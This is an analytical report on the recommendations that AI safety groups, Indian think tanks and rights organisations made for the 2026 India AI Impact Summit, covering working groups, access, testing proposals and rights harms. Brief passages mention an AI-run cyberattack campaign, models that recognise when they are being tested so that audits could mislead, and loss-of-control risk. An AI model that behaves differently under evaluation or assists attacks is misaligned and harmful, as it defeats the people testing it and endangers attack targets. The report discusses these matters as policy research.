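# Think tank and research institute recommendations for the India AI Impact Summit

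## What was the New Delhi summit, and how could outside organisations influence it?

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that the Indian government held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Twenty-two heads of state or government attended, along with delegations from more than 100 countries and the chief executives of leading AI companies. In the months before the summit, AI safety organisations, Indian think tanks, university centres and rights groups published papers and held events on what it should do, but only a few of them helped draft its documents.

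### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, dealt with the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on those risks, and several governments later founded AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025 widened the agenda to sustainability, the public interest and access to infrastructure, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026), counts 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

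The Indian organisers wanted to shift the summit's focus away from the safety of frontier models. In an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* the week before the summit, Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, said that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over the last two years "the worst has not come true". He said frontier safety was still under discussion, but his three goals for the summit were to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as a supplier of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, datasets and algorithms.

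A word count overstates the break with the earlier summits, because one of the official working groups dealt with safety and trust. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the group. He defended the change of emphasis in a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026). He said that opening the conversation with a tiny probability of existential risk is the wrong way to frame it where people may come to rely on AI for basic health care and education.

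### Who ran the process

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised the summit under the IndiaAI Mission. It gave the programme three themes, or "sutras": people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, or "chakras", sat beneath these themes. More than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to a government backgrounder, the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

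| Working group | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Training in AI skills and the transition of workers into new roles |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI systems that represent and serve diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | AI in research, and scientific collaboration between countries |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses less energy and fewer resources |
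| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to computing power, data and other foundations of AI |
| AI for Economic Development and Social Good | Spreading uses of AI that raise productivity and aid development |

India was building its domestic AI institutions over the same months. In January 2025 the government announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute, which IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described as a hub that universities and private partners would join to take up projects. According to the February 2026 backgrounder, the government was still "establishing" it. The government released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) in November 2025. They rest on seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and assign technical support to the institute. Ravindran led the committee that drafted them.

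### Chairing or advising a working group

The most direct way to influence the summit was to run one of its groups. Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He told Nidhi Singh that its members were all country representatives and international organisations. He was correcting a suggestion that companies had taken part, but the same rule excluded think tanks, universities and rights groups, and Ravindran himself took part because the IT ministry had appointed him.

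Much of a chair's power lies in the first draft. The group produced a plan for a shared repository of testing tools and a guidance note on AI governance. The note grew out of a base document that borrowed principles from the Indian guidelines, and members then held several rounds of discussion. In Singh and Ravindran, Ravindran says he and his co-chairs discussed mechanisms and wording but never disagreed about the substance. If that is right, most of the substance was already settled in the base document.

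Few outsiders could expect to chair one of these groups. AI Spectrum India's *India pushes inclusive AI ahead of Impact Summit 2026* reported that the Indian chair of the inclusion group was Rajesh Aggarwal, Maharashtra's chief secretary. The Indian chair of the economic growth group was Debjani Ghosh, a fellow of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

Advisers had a less direct role. The organisers set up "expert engagement groups" to which outside organisations contributed. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, worked throughout the process with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, and they contributed to two of these groups. The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* says that they helped to shape one of the summit's voluntary company commitments, on testing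 AI in more languages. This is the organisation's account of its own success, but the claim is specific.

Some chairs also held consultations. IT for Change, an Indian civil society group, joined three of them, on human capital, resilience and AI resources. Everyone else could respond through a web form. The form for IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* allowed 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words.

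### Knowledge partners and pre-summit events

CeRAI was also one of the summit's official knowledge partners, according to DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI's role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit*. In December 2025 it hosted a two-day conclave that was also an official event of the working group that its head chaired.

According to the programme for IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), public panels and closed roundtables ran at the same time on 11 December. The provisional speakers for the panels came from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Centre for Communication Governance and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. At the roundtables, about 20 people at a time, with others online, discussed the working group's two planned products. Mohammed Y Safirulla, an IndiaAI Mission director, said the working group's discussions in Chennai would "feed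 directly into" outcomes for the leaders' declaration (IIT Madras, 2025). His statement seems to apply more to the roundtables than to the public panels.

Organisations without a partnership could ask the government to recognise their own conference or workshop as a pre-summit event. Recognition was not hard to get. IndiaAI's list includes a forum on film and media in Mumbai, a coding workshop at a military medical college in Pune, a business school conclave with a student data contest, and a closed roundtable for around 20 people that the Tony Blair Institute held in London. So many events had the label that it cannot have counted for much by itself, and who attended mattered more.

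By that measure, the think tanks with good government connections did best. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, held a closed-door event in New Delhi with Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large Indian think tank. Abhishek Singh and Ravindran attended, as did the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, and senior staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the Oxford visitors then had separate meetings with Sood, Singh and a foreign ministry official. The ministry co-hosted another official pre-summit event, where Carnegie India (2025) brought together people using AI in agriculture, health care and education.

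Even organisations with good access could fail to change the summit, especially late in the planning. On 16 December, Carnegie India, ORF and ORF America held a closed roundtable in California for policymakers and technology leaders, meant to shape India's approach. According to ORF America's *The Need for New Deals*, participants urged India to give the summit a clear focus and not attempt every AI issue. Seven working groups were already meeting, and the agenda stayed as broad as before.

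### Papers and side events

Anyone could publish a paper without permission, so publishing gave the least assurance of being read. Many papers were tied to events. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) hosted 22 pre-summit events between August 2025 and January 2026 and collected their recommendations in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, which it expected to contribute to the leaders' declaration. Because ORF had been hosting officials for six months, it could reasonably hope that some of them would read the report.

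Others had no such expectation. In *Reframing Impact*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, asked whether civil society should engage with the summit at all, given its opaque organisation and "often box-checking participatory channels". It suggested that national and local campaigns might be a better use of the effort. Such writing is aimed more at other campaigners than at the host government.

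Side events during summit week drew the largest crowds. On 17 February the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance held a conference that the government recognised as an official satellite event. More than 400 people from over 55 countries came, and the organisers paid for about 50 experts, mostly from developing countries, to travel to Delhi. The organisers counted 144 participants from civil society and 46 from governments, so officials heard what the groups had to say. A research network on AI safety in the Global South also launched at the summit, and Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* lists Abhishek Singh and Ravindran among the speakers.

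Side events took place too late to have much chance of changing either of the safety group's two products. On 6 February, in a briefing for other civil society groups, Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) already described both, including the guidance note's mention of "red lines" (uses of AI that no one should permit). An argument that officials first heard at a side event on 17 February could still help to build alliances for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

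### Complaints about access

Judging by attendance, the New Delhi summit was far more open than its predecessors. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with a little over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) note in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that it was the first of the four summits not to be invitation-only. The Global Network Initiative attributes some of this openness to its talks with the Indian government, which began in March 2025.

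The sharpest complaint is in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the organisers did not let civil society attend on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, although heads of state and senior executives were there. The criticism is harder to dismiss because it comes from people at the Global Network Initiative and the Delhi law centre, which had about as much access as any outside group. However, Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* reports that most attendees were excluded from the main day, so the organisers were probably clearing the venue for political leaders and chief executives rather than singling out rights groups.

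Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, had predicted something like this from the timetable. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, analysed the summit's 793 public events and found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. That leaves about a quarter for universities, think tanks, charities and everyone else. Companies had a CEO roundtable and a place at the leaders' plenary, but there was no civil society plenary of similar standing.

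Ravindran pointed out that companies were absent from the safety working group too, but they had other ways to influence the summit. He recalled that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all offered support when his group suggested a shared repository. Companies also made their own commitments at the summit. Rights groups had no equivalent means of influence. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) called civil society engagement on rights "woefully absent from the start", which is too strong given the consultations and satellite events. Hickok and colleagues say more precisely that civil society groups receive more and more invitations to speak on panels, but governments still set the agenda and make decisions without them. They attribute part of the problem to the summit series having no secretariat or fixed procedure for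 outside contributions, which leaves each host to decide whom to admit and how.

Some groups had no formal channel, so they went through national delegations. Data Privacy Brasil's *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* explained that civil society groups held parallel events partly because they hoped government representatives would attend and take their arguments into the negotiations. A Brazilian group was better placed than most to try this because its government co-chaired the safety working group.

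## What did AI safety organisations ask for on frontier risk?

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published its recommendations on 15 February, the day before the summit opened. They begin as a letter to Prime Minister Modi, the scientific adviser Ajay Sood, the foreign minister S. Jaishankar and the IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw. The requests to governments had no immediate deadline, but others concerned that week's programme, and the organisers had almost no time left to add sessions. Unless officials had seen a draft, the programme requests were mainly a public statement of the institute's position.

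The institute left its best-known demand out of the letter to Modi. In October 2025 it had called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that is more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, said during summit week that more than 130,000 people had signed the call. The letter grouped the institute's aims under the summit's three themes: the ability of countries to audit the AI systems in use within their borders ("people"), energy-efficient computing ("planet"), and a role for developing countries in testing for extreme risks, including loss of human control over AI ("progress").

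This was a sensible way to approach the Indian government. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, Vaishnaw had linked safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness. The minister also called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and supported testing models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

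### The evidence in early 2026

The institute reported that, as of early 2026, AI agents had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human programmer about 55 minutes. A year earlier, they reached that rate only on tasks of under 10 minutes. The institute also cited a March 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to say that the length of these tasks was doubling roughly every seven months. But growth from 10 minutes to 55 in a year means a doubling about every five months, so progress was already faster than the trend the institute cited.

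The most telling example was a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used AI for 80–90% of the campaign, with people stepping in only occasionally. The institute called it the first documented large-scale attack to run without substantial human involvement. By June 2026, the discussion had moved to models that find software weaknesses by themselves and chain them into attacks. In Singh and Ravindran, Ravindran says people had not expected this.

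### Requests to the summit

After the November attack, the institute asked for a closed-door briefing for senior officials on how attackers exploit advanced AI. This was probably the easiest of its requests to meet, since a briefing needs only a few experts and no agreement between countries. Companies can also describe methods there that they would not publish.

Its most ambitious request concerned a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research facility that a group of states would run, like the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. The institute expected the summit to produce an action plan for it and set three conditions:

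- Researchers should build the capacity to evaluate safety "alongside" their access to computing power and models, and also as a "pre-requisite" for it.
- The facility should have physical and cyber protections that outsiders can audit, so that dangerous capabilities do not spread from it.
- Developing countries should share in owning and governing it, and not merely have access to equipment that others control.

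The first condition is unclear, because a country cannot build testing capacity both before it gets access and as it gets access. If testing comes first, the countries with the fewest evaluators will wait longest, which works against the third condition. The facility could avoid this by paying to train evaluators in those countries, but the institute did not propose that.

Mark Brakel, the institute's global policy director, argued for the same facility on other grounds in an interview for *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* (Singh, 2026). He said that India alone could not match the billions that American and Chinese companies spend, and that it should pool its money with Brazil, South Korea and France to build a shared model for uses such as health care and tutoring. The published remarks do not mention the safety conditions. Without them, the proposal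 looks odd coming from an organisation that wants to ban superintelligence, because a pooled laboratory strong enough to compete would add another entrant to the race.

The institute also asked the summit to discuss how the planned Global South network on AI safety could help countries evaluate advanced AI themselves and rely less on foreign assessments. It wanted the IndiaAI Safety Institute to present its model alongside its foreign counterparts, and it wanted development workers and safety researchers to look for ways to work together. It also asked for more frequent summits, arguing that AI develops too fast for an annual one. This is practical only for smaller meetings, because nobody could hold an event for 600,000 people every six months.

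### Requests to governments

| Subject | What the institute asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| National audits | Build the capacity to test and govern any AI system in use in the country, wherever its developer is based |
| Developers | Obtain safety guarantees in proportion to the risk, from fraud and deepfakes to weapons and loss of control |
| Contact points | Name a national contact for AI safety, even where no safety institute exists |
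| Languages | Support safety testing in many languages, since models trained mainly on data from rich countries may fail elsewhere |
| National data | Ask for fair payment and technology transfer in return for language and cultural data that help with testing |
| Market power | Join other emerging economies in demanding safety documents and tests before deployment, for child safety and catastrophic risk |
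| Legal status | Outlaw legal personhood for AI, so that companies stay responsible for what their systems do |
| BRICS | Make AI safety a shared commitment of this group of emerging economies, which India chairs in 2026 |
| Jobs | Study how automation, for example of call centres, may affect employment and growth |

The request for safety guarantees covers the gravest risks but is the vaguest. The institute did not say what a guarantee would contain, who would check it or what would happen if a developer broke it. The institute also did not discuss a drawback of its advice on national data. If every country charges for its language data, testers in poorer countries may have less of it to share.

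### From national autonomy to safety

The institute connected these requests by calling AI safety governance and strategic autonomy "inseparable". People can misuse AI to make biological weapons or to manipulate a population, so a country's security depends partly on systems that foreign companies build. A country that cannot test those systems has to trust the developer or another state. It therefore needs its own auditors, and a group of large markets can together demand the access those auditors need. The institute cited India's 900 million consumers as an example of how a country can turn dependence into leverage.

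This gives a government with little interest in existential risk a reason to pay for testing. Testing works best for harms that a local laboratory can find and a local regulator can stop, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil. It works less well for extreme risks. An Indian audit would not stop someone in another country from designing a pathogen with an AI model, and it would miss models that a company uses only internally. Tallinn said at the summit that he worried far more about what was happening inside the leading laboratories than about how AI was being deployed. If he is right, audits of deployed systems miss the main danger. The institute itself reported that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so even a good audit might mislead.

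Governments also disagree about what autonomy means. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes three versions. For India, autonomy meant building its own AI; for France, independence from concentrated technological power; and for the United States, other countries adopting American technology under local control. A minister could accept everything the institute said about autonomy and still spend the whole budget on an Indian model, leaving nothing for testing.

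The appeal to market power has a similar weakness. According to DQ Channels, Brakel told reporters that "demand-side countries", meaning those other than the United States and China, could achieve a lot by acting together. Ravindran suggested in June that India might use access to its market as leverage. But he thought governments, more than companies, would probably control access to the most capable models, so India would have to bargain with other states. The United States and China hold roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The American government opposes formal global governance of AI, although Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests it may accept voluntary cooperation.

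A threat to close a market works only if the government is ready to do without the product, but many developing countries came to Delhi wanting more AI. Public purchasing is a more believable source of pressure, because a ministry can refuse to buy a system without test results. CIOL (2026) reported that speakers at a summit-week briefing mentioned this option. BRICS would be an awkward forum for the coalition Brakel described, because China is a member.

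### A separate track for advanced AI

A year earlier, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) had instead proposed discussing frontier risk among fewer countries. The memo, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was written before the Paris summit and addressed the series as a whole. Its 30 authors did not all agree with every recommendation. They included Imane Bello, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work with international bodies, and Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded AI Safety Connect, a group that convenes meetings on frontier safety.

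They proposed two tracks. Track 1 would cover the safety and governance of advanced AI, which they defined as systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day. Countries with strong AI industries, research talent or regulation would be its members, and they would set its agenda and choose future hosts. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest. It would be open to many more countries, and the host would set its agenda. Any political declaration would focus on Track 1. The summits would remain annual, with smaller technical and ministerial meetings in between, which is a more practical way to keep pace with AI than adding summits.

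The memo argued that small groups reach agreements more easily and that no other forum specialised in the most capable systems. Lucia Velasco, the lead author, put it more bluntly to Transformer before the Delhi summit, asking why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that develops no advanced AI. The memo accepted that the split might look artificial and that countries outside Track 1 might feel excluded.

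Their list of possible members has 15 countries and the European Union. It includes India but not Brazil or any African country. Under this plan, one of the co-chairs of the Delhi safety group would have had no seat in the main talks on safety. The Future of Life Institute's idea of national contact points would soften this exclusion, because information about threats could reach every country even if only a few negotiated. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (July 2026), Velasco, Schuler and colleagues renewed the call for two tracks, arguing that wider public engagement should not come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI.

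### Proposals during summit week

AI Safety Connect held three events in New Delhi, with the Future of Life Institute among its sponsors. At a press briefing that week, its speakers called for common testing standards, certification, and technology to verify that developers follow the rules. They wanted safety to be closer to an enforceable requirement than a voluntary promise.

The group asked much less of companies when it met them in person. Asianet Newsable's *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event* (2026) describes an evening event on 19 February with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others. Vaishnaw had announced the companies' voluntary commitments a few hours earlier. Cyrus Hodes, the other co-founder, complained that these commitments did not address how companies assess risks before deployment or "how we hold each other accountable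 when things go wrong". The founders then asked companies to develop a shared language on safety, let governments help write standards, and bring a commitment, a pilot or a metric to the next meeting. A company could meet the last request with a metric of its own choosing, which falls well short of the accountability Hodes wanted. The group may have asked for less because it meets every six months and needs the companies to come back.

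A ministerial panel the next day produced more specific ideas. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat who moderated it, asked about an international centre for responding to AI incidents. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said that shared reporting should come first. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already reported on how they manage AI risks, under a voluntary code known as the Hiroshima process. Cormann wanted them to report failures and near misses as well. Over time, this reporting could grow into a centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories, without penalties for companies that report in good faith. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, asked for better testing tools and new research priorities, which came out in August as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

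Tallinn wanted the leading laboratories to slow down. He argued that the cost of frontier AI makes it easier to control, because nobody can run a ten-billion-dollar project illegally. However, the law would have to apply where the laboratories are, and Tallinn himself said that the United States hesitates to interfere because it relies on AI for its economic power. One advantage of Cormann's plan is that willing countries can start without American legislation.

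The campaign group PauseAI asked for the most. Its petition and email campaign, PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, called for three things:

- mandatory independent safety evaluations before companies deploy the most powerful systems
- international oversight with real powers of enforcement
- binding commitments to stop countries from competing to have the weakest rules

The email tool let people write to policymakers in 13 countries, including Britain, France and Nigeria, but not India. The campaign could therefore put pressure on some delegations, but it gave Indian citizens no ready way to write to their own government, which set the agenda.

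### Whether to begin with existential risk

Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's organisers, responded to such concerns in an interview by saying that "the worst has not come true", though he accepted that risks remained and gave the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about models that did not exist during those years. In the week before the interview appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that their own tests could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models, though this does not prove that harm is likely. Stephen Clare, the lead writer of the 2026 safety report, told the AI Safety Connect briefing that some companies had added safeguards because tests could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons.

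Ravindran made a better argument when he objected to opening with existential risk, which he put at "0.0001 percent", in places where people need AI for basic services. He also said that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters, but that figure includes access, so it doesn't show how much attention safety got.

Ravindran's percentage matters more, though he was probably speaking loosely. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. Better health care for hundreds of millions of people could easily outweigh that, and he would be right to put it first. At a risk of 1%, the expected deaths rise to 80 million, and putting health care first becomes much harder to defend. Ravindran gave no source for his number, and the safety groups gave no estimate of their own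 in their requests to the summit.

Some people in the safety field conceded part of his point. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, told Transformer that the field had not done a good job of bringing in the Global South, "which is a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said that mainstream safety discussions had not adequately included the region's expertise and realities.

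Others argued that development makes safety more urgent. According to Asianet Newsable, Donahoe said AI will not spread widely if people do not trust it, so it is wrong to treat safety as an obstacle to innovation. Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute, a think tank on long-term governance, pointed out that 40% of ChatGPT's users live in middle-income countries and many people use it for health advice. Dwan questioned whether its training covered the diseases common in India, Nigeria or Indonesia. This is a strong reply to Ravindran, because the more people depend on AI for basic services, the more its failures will hurt them. But it supports testing for reliability, which he also wanted, and has little bearing on loss of control.

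Miailhe said that India "cannot afford to ignore the race to superintelligence", but also that governments must protect workers, children and democratic institutions now. He objected to the number of topics. He told Transformer that, with seven working groups, a good consultant would advise the organisers to push one thing, "maybe two".

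## What did Indian institutes and rights groups ask for on evaluation and inclusion?

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) reduced its 22 pre-summit events to seven recommendations, which it published in the month of the summit. Four of them are easy to state:

- Invest in training, and treat experts in fields such as health and agriculture as AI talent alongside engineers.
- Build AI services on digital public infrastructure, the shared public systems such as India's digital identity and payment networks.
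- Plan data centres together with energy and water supplies.
- Form coalitions between "tech middle powers", such as India, Japan and Brazil, and other developing countries.

The other three cover testing, data and India's own role in AI.

On testing, participants noted that AI safety has no universal "gold standards" and that governance was developing through checks on particular uses. ORF therefore recommended rules that adapt to context, and it favoured regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Context-specific rules suit finished products, because a tutoring app and a crop adviser fail in different ways and a small company may not be able to afford to comply with rules written for a large one. They suit the general-purpose models behind these products less well, because a model that can help with a cyberattack can do so whatever use a ministry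 has approved. That is a good reason for the common testing standards that speakers at AI Safety Connect's briefing wanted. ORF also did not say who would check each use or pay for the work.

ORF warned that developing countries could supply the data for AI while still depending on foreign models. It wanted local data protection laws with clear rules on consent before anyone trains a model on personal data, and rules for newer forms of data, such as software-generated "synthetic" data.

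ORF advised India to deploy AI across its huge domestic market and export what works, "rather than competing in a frontier model race it need not win". It argued that India's many languages and industries could make the country a testing ground for AI that works in places with few resources. The top civil servant at the IT ministry had already said in January that India could be the world's "use case capital", so ORF was partly endorsing official policy. But the government was also giving Indian start-ups large subsidies to build foundation models, and ORF's advice implied a clearer choice between deploying AI and building such models.

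The seven final recommendations are vaguer than some of the ideas behind them. Participants in Cairo proposed a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund. A roundtable in Johannesburg proposed an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the world's financial system. None of these is among the seven. A recommendation to "prioritise trust and resilience" is harder for negotiators to accept or reject than a proposal for a fund.

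### CeRAI's tests and the safety commons

CeRAI, the centre that Ravindran heads at IIT Madras, was already building the kind of tests that ORF's approach needs. At a conclave on 7 October 2025, IIT Madras (2025) announced a tool that imitates a person talking to a chatbot, runs the chatbot through set test plans and reports on its accuracy, robustness and fairness. CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* lists seven test plans, 48 metrics and more than 400 test cases. With only about eight cases per metric, spread over several Indian languages, the tool will mostly catch large failures, even though one case can serve several metrics.

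CeRAI also released IndiCASA, a dataset of about 2,500 sentences for measuring bias in language models. It pairs stereotypes about caste, gender, religion, disability and socioeconomic status with sentences that contradict them. The researchers started with an older Indian dataset, used language models to produce variations, and had linguists and social scientists review all of them.

There is good evidence that India needs its own tests. *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*, by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), cites a study in which most of the open-source language models tested produced more harmful speech in conversations about caste than in conversations about race. A developer who tested only for racial bias would miss this. Translating a foreign test does not solve the problem, because moving a benchmark between cultures breaks some of the assumptions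 that make it valid, as Berkeley AI researcher Rodolfo Corona says in Asianet Newsable's *India a pivotal force in shaping inclusive AI for the Global South*. Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* adds that users are the first to notice when a model does not fit their culture, but laboratories in San Francisco, working mostly from English data, shape how it answers.

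Tests before release cannot catch every problem, so Ravindran and a CeRAI colleague, Geetha Raju, proposed a system for reporting AI incidents in India. It would have one central portal, a federated national database and a six-level process for managing each incident. The conclave discussed incident reporting in the same session as self-regulation through voluntary commitments. If reporting is also voluntary, the system will probably get the fewest reports from the companies with the most to hide.

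In December, CeRAI's second conclave discussed sharing such resources between countries. Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, gave the keynote. The proposed "AI Safety Commons" would hold datasets, benchmarks, testing tools, examples of good practice and governance protocols. About ten weeks before the summit, the IIT Madras programme still listed the "need and interest" in such a repository as a question for discussion. Governments later endorsed the idea as the Trusted AI Commons, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* lists the name change as one sign of unresolved disagreement.

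If Corona is right, the commons will be more useful for sharing methods than finished tests. A Brazilian regulator would learn very little from a caste dataset, but Brazilian researchers could use the method behind it to build their own.

The December discussions on governance were less developed. Participants looked for "realistic roadmaps" to turn principles into working rules, mainly for developing countries. In October, V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, had asked how anyone would certify a chatbot for schools and whether a "censor board" should decide its content. These questions are harder because a testing tool can check the chatbot's facts but can't determine what it should teach.

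### Carnegie India and the case for adoption

In an August 2024 paper, well before the summit, Carnegie India called AI safety "a policy imperative for India" and considered what a national safety institute could do. It also argued that the new network of safety institutes would succeed only if their frameworks worked together, even though the institutes had different legal powers. The European Union's AI Office, for example, can enforce the law, while Britain's institute had no regulatory powers.

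By December 2025 the think tank's public message was mostly about adoption. At its pre-summit event with the foreign ministry, its director, Rudra Chaudhuri, said that discussions in the United States and China often revolved around superintelligence, while India focused on "AI's real-world impact today" (The Tribune, *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation*, 2025). He cited an AI service that advises 16 million Indian farmers on their crops in 19 or 20 languages, though that figure doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

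Chaudhuri called regulation "obviously important". According to New Kerala's *India's AI Advantage* (2025), he added that the government did not seem to want to regulate AI while innovation was still developing, but he did not criticise that position. He also wanted a pragmatic American policy on chip exports, because India expects to become a major hub for data centres.

Chaudhuri focused on adoption but was also willing to discuss frontier AI, and he attended the closed-door event that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held in New Delhi. After the summit, Carnegie India argued that spreading AI's benefits should not have to wait until the safety questions are settled.

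The government felt the same urgency. The Atlantic Council quotes S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's secretary, who called AI "probably the last opportunity" for developing countries to grow rich before their populations grow old. An official who believes this would see delay as a serious harm, and would accept a safety rule only if it was worth the time it took.

### Voluntary rules that countries have to keep

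The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a security research institute in New Delhi, published *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* on 1 January 2026. In it, Lele and Pradhan (2026) asked for voluntary frameworks with measurable goals and deadlines. They had good reason to worry about follow-through, because only a quarter of the countries that signed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had put its policy tools into practice.

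They did not want binding international rules, which they thought would hold back developing countries and preserve rich countries' technological lead. But they also said that commitments within a voluntary framework "may be made obligatory to a limited extent". Perhaps they meant that a country could choose whether to join but would have duties once it joined. The closest they came to an example was a shared pool of health, climate and satellite data, where members would have minimal obligations to contribute and could withhold data for reasons of sovereignty. They did not say what would happen to a member that contributed nothing.

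Their most concrete request was for shared computing power. Countries with spare capacity would pool it, and researchers from the Global South would get access according to need. They also wanted India to promote AI that runs on ordinary processors, which are much cheaper than the specialised chips most large models need.

Lele and Pradhan warned that rich countries could use "responsible AI" as a cover for denying technology to poorer ones. They accepted safety standards, but wanted them to be optional, with clear and public criteria for calling a system unsafe. This conflicts with one of the Future of Life Institute's conditions for a shared research facility, that the capacity to evaluate safety should be a "pre-requisite" for access. To India, a test that a country must pass before it gets the technology could look a lot like an export control.

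They also proposed lighter compliance for AI in priority areas such as farm advice and neglected diseases, and closer scrutiny for uses such as surveillance. Lighter compliance is reasonable for low-stakes services, but some of the most serious failures have occurred in health and welfare.

### What the rights groups objected to

A few days before the summit, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group, published its report describing harms already happening in India, many of them in public services. Since July 2025, pregnant women, new mothers and others have had to pass a facial recognition check to collect take-home food rations. Workers who hand out the rations reported that the app fails in poor light or with a weak signal, and many rural women have no phone of their own to receive the login code. In Haryana, a state database wrongly listed people as dead,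 which stopped their pensions.

The report also challenged the idea of India as a laboratory. It cited a study of AI diagnosis in Indian health care, which found that clinics collected training data while treating patients. Staff did not prioritize explaining this to poor and rural patients, and any consent was neither informed nor freely given. Becoming a "use case capital" requires people to test products on, and these patients had little chance to refuse. ORF's recommendation on consent would help only if someone enforced it at the clinic.

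Other examples concern the state's use of AI against minorities. Maharashtra's chief minister announced a tool to identify alleged Bangladeshi immigrants by their speech, and said it was already 60% accurate. Linguists doubt such a tool can work, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali. A week before the summit, the ruling party's branch in Assam posted an AI-generated video of the state's chief minister shooting at two visibly Muslim men, then deleted it after widespread criticism.

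The report's 35 recommendations go well beyond testing. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate wanted binding law, liability for harm, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It also wanted bans on predictive policing and on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and a right for communities to demand explanations and have a system withdrawn. The long list sets no priorities, and many of the requests went to a government that the report accuses of taking part in the abuse. Foreign delegations and other campaigners were more likely than the government to act on them.

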